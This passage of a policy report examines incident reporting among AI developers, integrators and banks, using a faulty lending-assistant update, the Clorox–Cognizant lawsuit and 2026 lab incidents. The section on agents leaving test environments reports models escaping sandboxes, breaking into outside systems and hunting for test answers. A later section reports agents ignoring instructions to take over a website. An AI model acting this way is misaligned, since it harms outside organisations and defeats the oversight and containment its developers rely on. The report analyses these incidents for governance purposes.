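None of the rules for developers requires them to tell their customers. Anthropic might report a dangerous fault in Claude to the AI Office and to California without telling any integrators. The partner agreement doesn't fill this gap, because it places the 72-hour duty on partners and no matching duty on Anthropic. It also has no clause about wrong answers from the model.

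### A faulty update, hour by hour

Suppose the fictional bank receives 300 loan applications a day, 30 of them from self-employed people. The integrator moves the lending assistant to a new version of the model, which applies the instruction about three months of deposits more literally than the old one. The assistant now underestimates the income of ten self-employed applicants a day. Loan officers correct two of the ten estimates, and the bank wrongly refuses the other eight applicants.

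- Monday, 9:00 (hour 0): The integrator switches versions. The assistant responds normally, so nobody receives an alert.
- Monday, 15:00 (hour 6): The first wrong refusals have gone out. One loan officer has corrected an estimate but thinks it was a one-off.
- Tuesday, 15:00 (hour 30): Two officers compare notes and tell their manager that the assistant keeps underestimating self-employed applicants.
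- Tuesday, 17:00 (hour 32): The manager tells officers to assess these applicants without the assistant, and calls the integrator. The bank has wrongly refused about 16 people.
- Wednesday, 9:00 (hour 48): The integrator has saved the prompts, drafts and settings. It runs old loan files through both versions, finds the difference and restores the old version.
- Wednesday, 13:00 (hour 52): The bank's incident team meets to decide whether this was a major incident under DORA.
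- Wednesday, 15:00 (hour 54): If the team says yes, and the bank became aware of an incident when the officers spoke up, its first notice is due now. The four hours after classification would run until 17:00, but the 24-hour limit comes first.

If the bank sent its first notice at 15:00, the second report would be due on Saturday afternoon.

The bank could act fastest because it needed nobody's permission to stop using the drafts. The integrator could turn off the assistant or go back to the old version, if the developer hadn't retired that version. The cloud host could suspend the integrator's account, but this might also shut down other systems running on it. The developer could withdraw the new version, but that would affect thousands of customers for whom it worked well.

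It also mattered that the integrator saved its records before restoring the old version. Once Article 73 applies to credit systems, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The bank will want to stop the harm immediately, so the integrator should be able to save a complete copy of the settings in minutes.

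Restoring the old version doesn't help the people already refused. The bank doesn't know which 16 refusals were wrong, so a loan officer has to reassess the 60 self-employed applicants from those two days by hand. At 45 minutes each, this takes one officer 45 hours, or six working days. If nobody had noticed the error for 60 working days, the bank would have had 480 wrong refusals among 1,800 applications, and reassessing all 1,800 would take one officer 180 working days.

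### Who has to hear about it?

The bank would probably decide that it doesn't have to report the faulty update to its financial supervisor. DORA defines an incident as something that compromises the security of the bank's systems, and a model that follows an instruction too literally probably doesn't do that. Even if it does, the incident must also meet several thresholds to count as major. It lasted more than 24 hours, which meets one threshold, but it affected only about 3 percent of applicants, below the threshold of 10 percent. If the bank paid each of the 16 people €5,000, the average loss in the earlier claim, the total would be €80,000, below the €100,000 threshold for costs.

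After 60 working days, the same payments would come to €2.4 million, and the case for reporting would be much stronger. Thresholds like these spare supervisors from reading about every small fault. But supervisors then hear mainly about faults that banks caught late, and banks that catch faults early don't share what they learned.

The AI Act's reporting duty won't help in practice until the postponed rules on credit systems apply in December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the delay didn't weaken the underlying requirements for risk management and human oversight. Once the rules apply, a bank that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, here the integrator, which must report it to the authority. The 15-day reporting deadline can start when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so a bank that waits a week to tell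 the integrator may leave it only eight days to report.

Even then, the 16 refusals might not count as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) explains that an incident or malfunction must lead to a listed harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The requirement for an incident or malfunction is easy to meet, since Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy.

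The second part is harder to answer. Discrimination law doesn't generally protect people for being self-employed, but the refusals could still be unlawful if they fell mostly on women or on one ethnic group. *Serious incident reporting*, a guide by the vendor Standard Intelligence, gives the example of a credit system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. That example is more extreme than the photographer's case, and the guide doesn't bind any authority. To answer, the bank would have to study who the 16 people were, and it may not hold data on their ethnicity.

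If the bank is the provider, for example because the assistant carries its name, it may have less to report under the AI Act. Article 73 limits reporting to breaches of fundamental rights when a provider already has equivalent duties under another EU law, and DORA may well qualify. The limit would make little difference in the photographer's case, because a breach of fundamental rights is the only listed harm it is likely to involve.

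The 16 applicants may never learn what happened. DORA requires a bank to tell clients about an incident that affects their financial interests only if the incident is major. The applicants could ask why they were refused, but few would know they had a particular reason to ask.

Other banks have little protection too. If five banks use the same assistant and one has an incident, the integrator's contracts may require it to warn the other four. From December 2027, if a provider finds that its high-risk system doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements, the Act will also require it to correct the system and inform deployers. But if a sixth bank uses a different integrator's assistant built on the same version of the model, the bank that had the incident, its integrator and the developer have no general duty to warn the sixth bank.

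### Events that trigger no report

Many smaller events stay out of every official record, though a contract or another law may sometimes require a report:

- The assistant fails at an American bank for three hours, which is below the service provider's four-hour threshold.
- The integrator takes it offline for a day of planned maintenance, which the American rule exempts, as FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) explains.
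- The assistant requests the wrong customer's account, and the core system blocks the lookup.
- A developer discovers that its model often misreads handwritten invoices, but doesn't know of any serious harm.

The blocked lookup is a near miss. A training firm points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses. The code of practice does, but it only requires developers to consider them when they reassess their risks. Since the code covers developers, it wouldn't require the integrator or the bank to record the blocked lookup. They would be wise to record it anyway, because another client's core system might have allowed the same request.

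DORA lets a bank voluntarily notify its supervisor of a significant cyber threat before any harm occurs, and the European Commission has specified what the notice should contain. There is no similar form for reporting a model that has begun to make bad estimates.

### Clorox and Cognizant's help desk

Much can depend on an integrator's routine work, such as resetting passwords. In August 2023, a cyberattack disrupted production at Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for about $380 million. According to the complaint, the attacker telephoned, claimed to be an employee and asked for a new password. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset the login without checking who was calling, although Clorox had given them a procedure for this. It also alleges that Cognizant then slowed the recovery.

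Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity, and that Clorox's own defences were poor. Clorox's complaint quotes recordings of the calls, which are stronger evidence than recollections, but Clorox chose the excerpts. The recordings also can't show how much of the damage better defences at Clorox would have prevented.

The case shows that even an integrator's most ordinary access can be enough to stop a client's factories, and that the two companies may disagree afterwards about what the integrator was supposed to protect. Clorox had to tell its investors about the attack, even though it blames Cognizant's staff for letting the attacker in. The case had nothing to do with AI, so it is not evidence that Cognizant's work with Claude is unsafe.

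An AI agent on the help desk could make this kind of mistake more or less likely. A caller might talk the agent into a reset, and the same trick might then work at every client that uses the same agent. But conventional software can block any reset until the caller passes an identity check, whatever the agent recommends, while a tired employee who can reset passwords directly could skip that check.

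### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were supposed to take place in closed environments. OpenAI (2026) said its models had found a previously unknown flaw in a supplier's software and used it to reach the internet. It said they then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test.

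Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different cause, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the misunderstanding meant that it did. In six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations, mostly while believing they were part of the exercise.

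| | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that Anthropic or OpenAI described as breached | Hugging Face, plus accounts on a few other services | Three, which Anthropic didn't name |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity; OpenAI also noticed something unusual internally | Anthropic, in a review of old tests |
| When | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had publicly identified its models as the source | The earliest incident was in April; Anthropic found all three by July 24 |
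| When the affected organisations heard | Hugging Face already knew | Anthropic sent notices on July 27; the two it could reach hadn't noticed |

These tests are weak evidence about how an integrator's agents behave at a bank. The models' task was to break into something, and they ran without the usual filters against misuse. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. An agent that handles insurance claims has a very different task, and a well-designed system also limits what the agent's login can access.

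The misunderstanding with Irregular is more relevant to integrators. Two companies with strong security expertise worked on the same test environment, and neither knew it was open to the internet. A bank and its integrator could just as easily each assume that the other had restricted an agent's login. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. That is a good way to avoid arguing about blame while the fault remains, but it is much harder to do when one company is seeking $380 million from the other.

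### The EU's response

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face formal proceedings under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies formal questions after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

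By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could begin that month or in January, according to the Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of annual sales.

Lawyers disagree mainly about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models internally. Those who think it does argue that a developer has to assess and reduce the risks of its models, and that a test in which a model breaks into another company suggests the developer did this badly. This seems the better view where outsiders suffer harm, but no court has settled the question.

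Two other OpenAI incidents show that the reporting threshold is unclear. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over a German website in May. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, although Hennis doubts the law required one, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

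There may be a good reason for treating the two differently, but outsiders can't check it because the Commission hasn't published when the first report arrived or which article it came under. In September, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised its own rules on when to disclose such events (*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). An integrator that can't tell what a developer will report to regulators has even less reason to expect a warning itself.

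### Would sharing incident reports help?

The best evidence for sharing incident reports comes from the test incidents. OpenAI published its account on July 21, which led Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later. By July 24, Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, which it had missed for about three months.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called for far more detail about the Hugging Face incident "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). An open letter that Uuk describes goes further, urging the EU to verify what developers report, because the strictest duties currently rely on developers' own declarations.

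Public databases also record incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, which includes an entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* states the aim of aligning EU reports with the OECD's work, which would make it easier to compare incidents across countries. But the monitor draws on news stories, so it would probably miss an incident such as 16 wrongly refused loans, which journalists are unlikely to hear about.

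For faults like that, a confidential exchange among banks, integrators and developers would probably work better than a public database. American aviation has had something similar since 1976. Pilots and other staff send safety reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before publishing them. Aviation regulators generally waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

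Companies have serious reasons to keep incidents confidential. A report can identify a client, expose its customers' data or describe an unfixed weakness. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its incidents to protect the organisations affected. A bank that admits to wrongly refusing applicants may also give evidence to people who want to sue it.

The partner agreement requires an integrator to keep non-public information about Anthropic's technology and products confidential. If Anthropic privately warned an integrator about a fault in Claude, the integrator might not be free to pass the warning on to its clients. The integrator's own test findings are probably exempt, because the agreement excludes information that a partner develops independently. A cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing them, since the cap on liability doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality.

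These objections apply much more strongly to publishing full records than to issuing a short warning. In the lending example, a useful notice would need to give only the model version, the date of the change, the task (estimating income from deposits and invoices) and the group affected. It could leave out the bank's name, the applicants and the number of refusals. The company could withhold details of a security flaw until a fix was available. An exchange could also adopt the principle, already in the EU's code, that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Applicants could still sue, and should be able to, but companies might be less afraid to report.

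Warnings could also be wrong or too frequent. The new version in the example followed the integrator's instruction, so a bank with a better instruction might have no problem. A bank that turned off its assistant whenever another bank reported a fault would do a lot of unnecessary manual work. It would make more sense to treat each warning as a reason to test, which a bank could do the same day by running its test set of old loan files through the new version.

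The developer is best placed to warn about faults because it can reach every account that uses the model, including those at competing integrators. It would need integrators to report suspected faults and to pass its warnings on to clients without their own accounts. Anthropic could add both duties to its partner agreement and mark fault warnings as information that partners may share.
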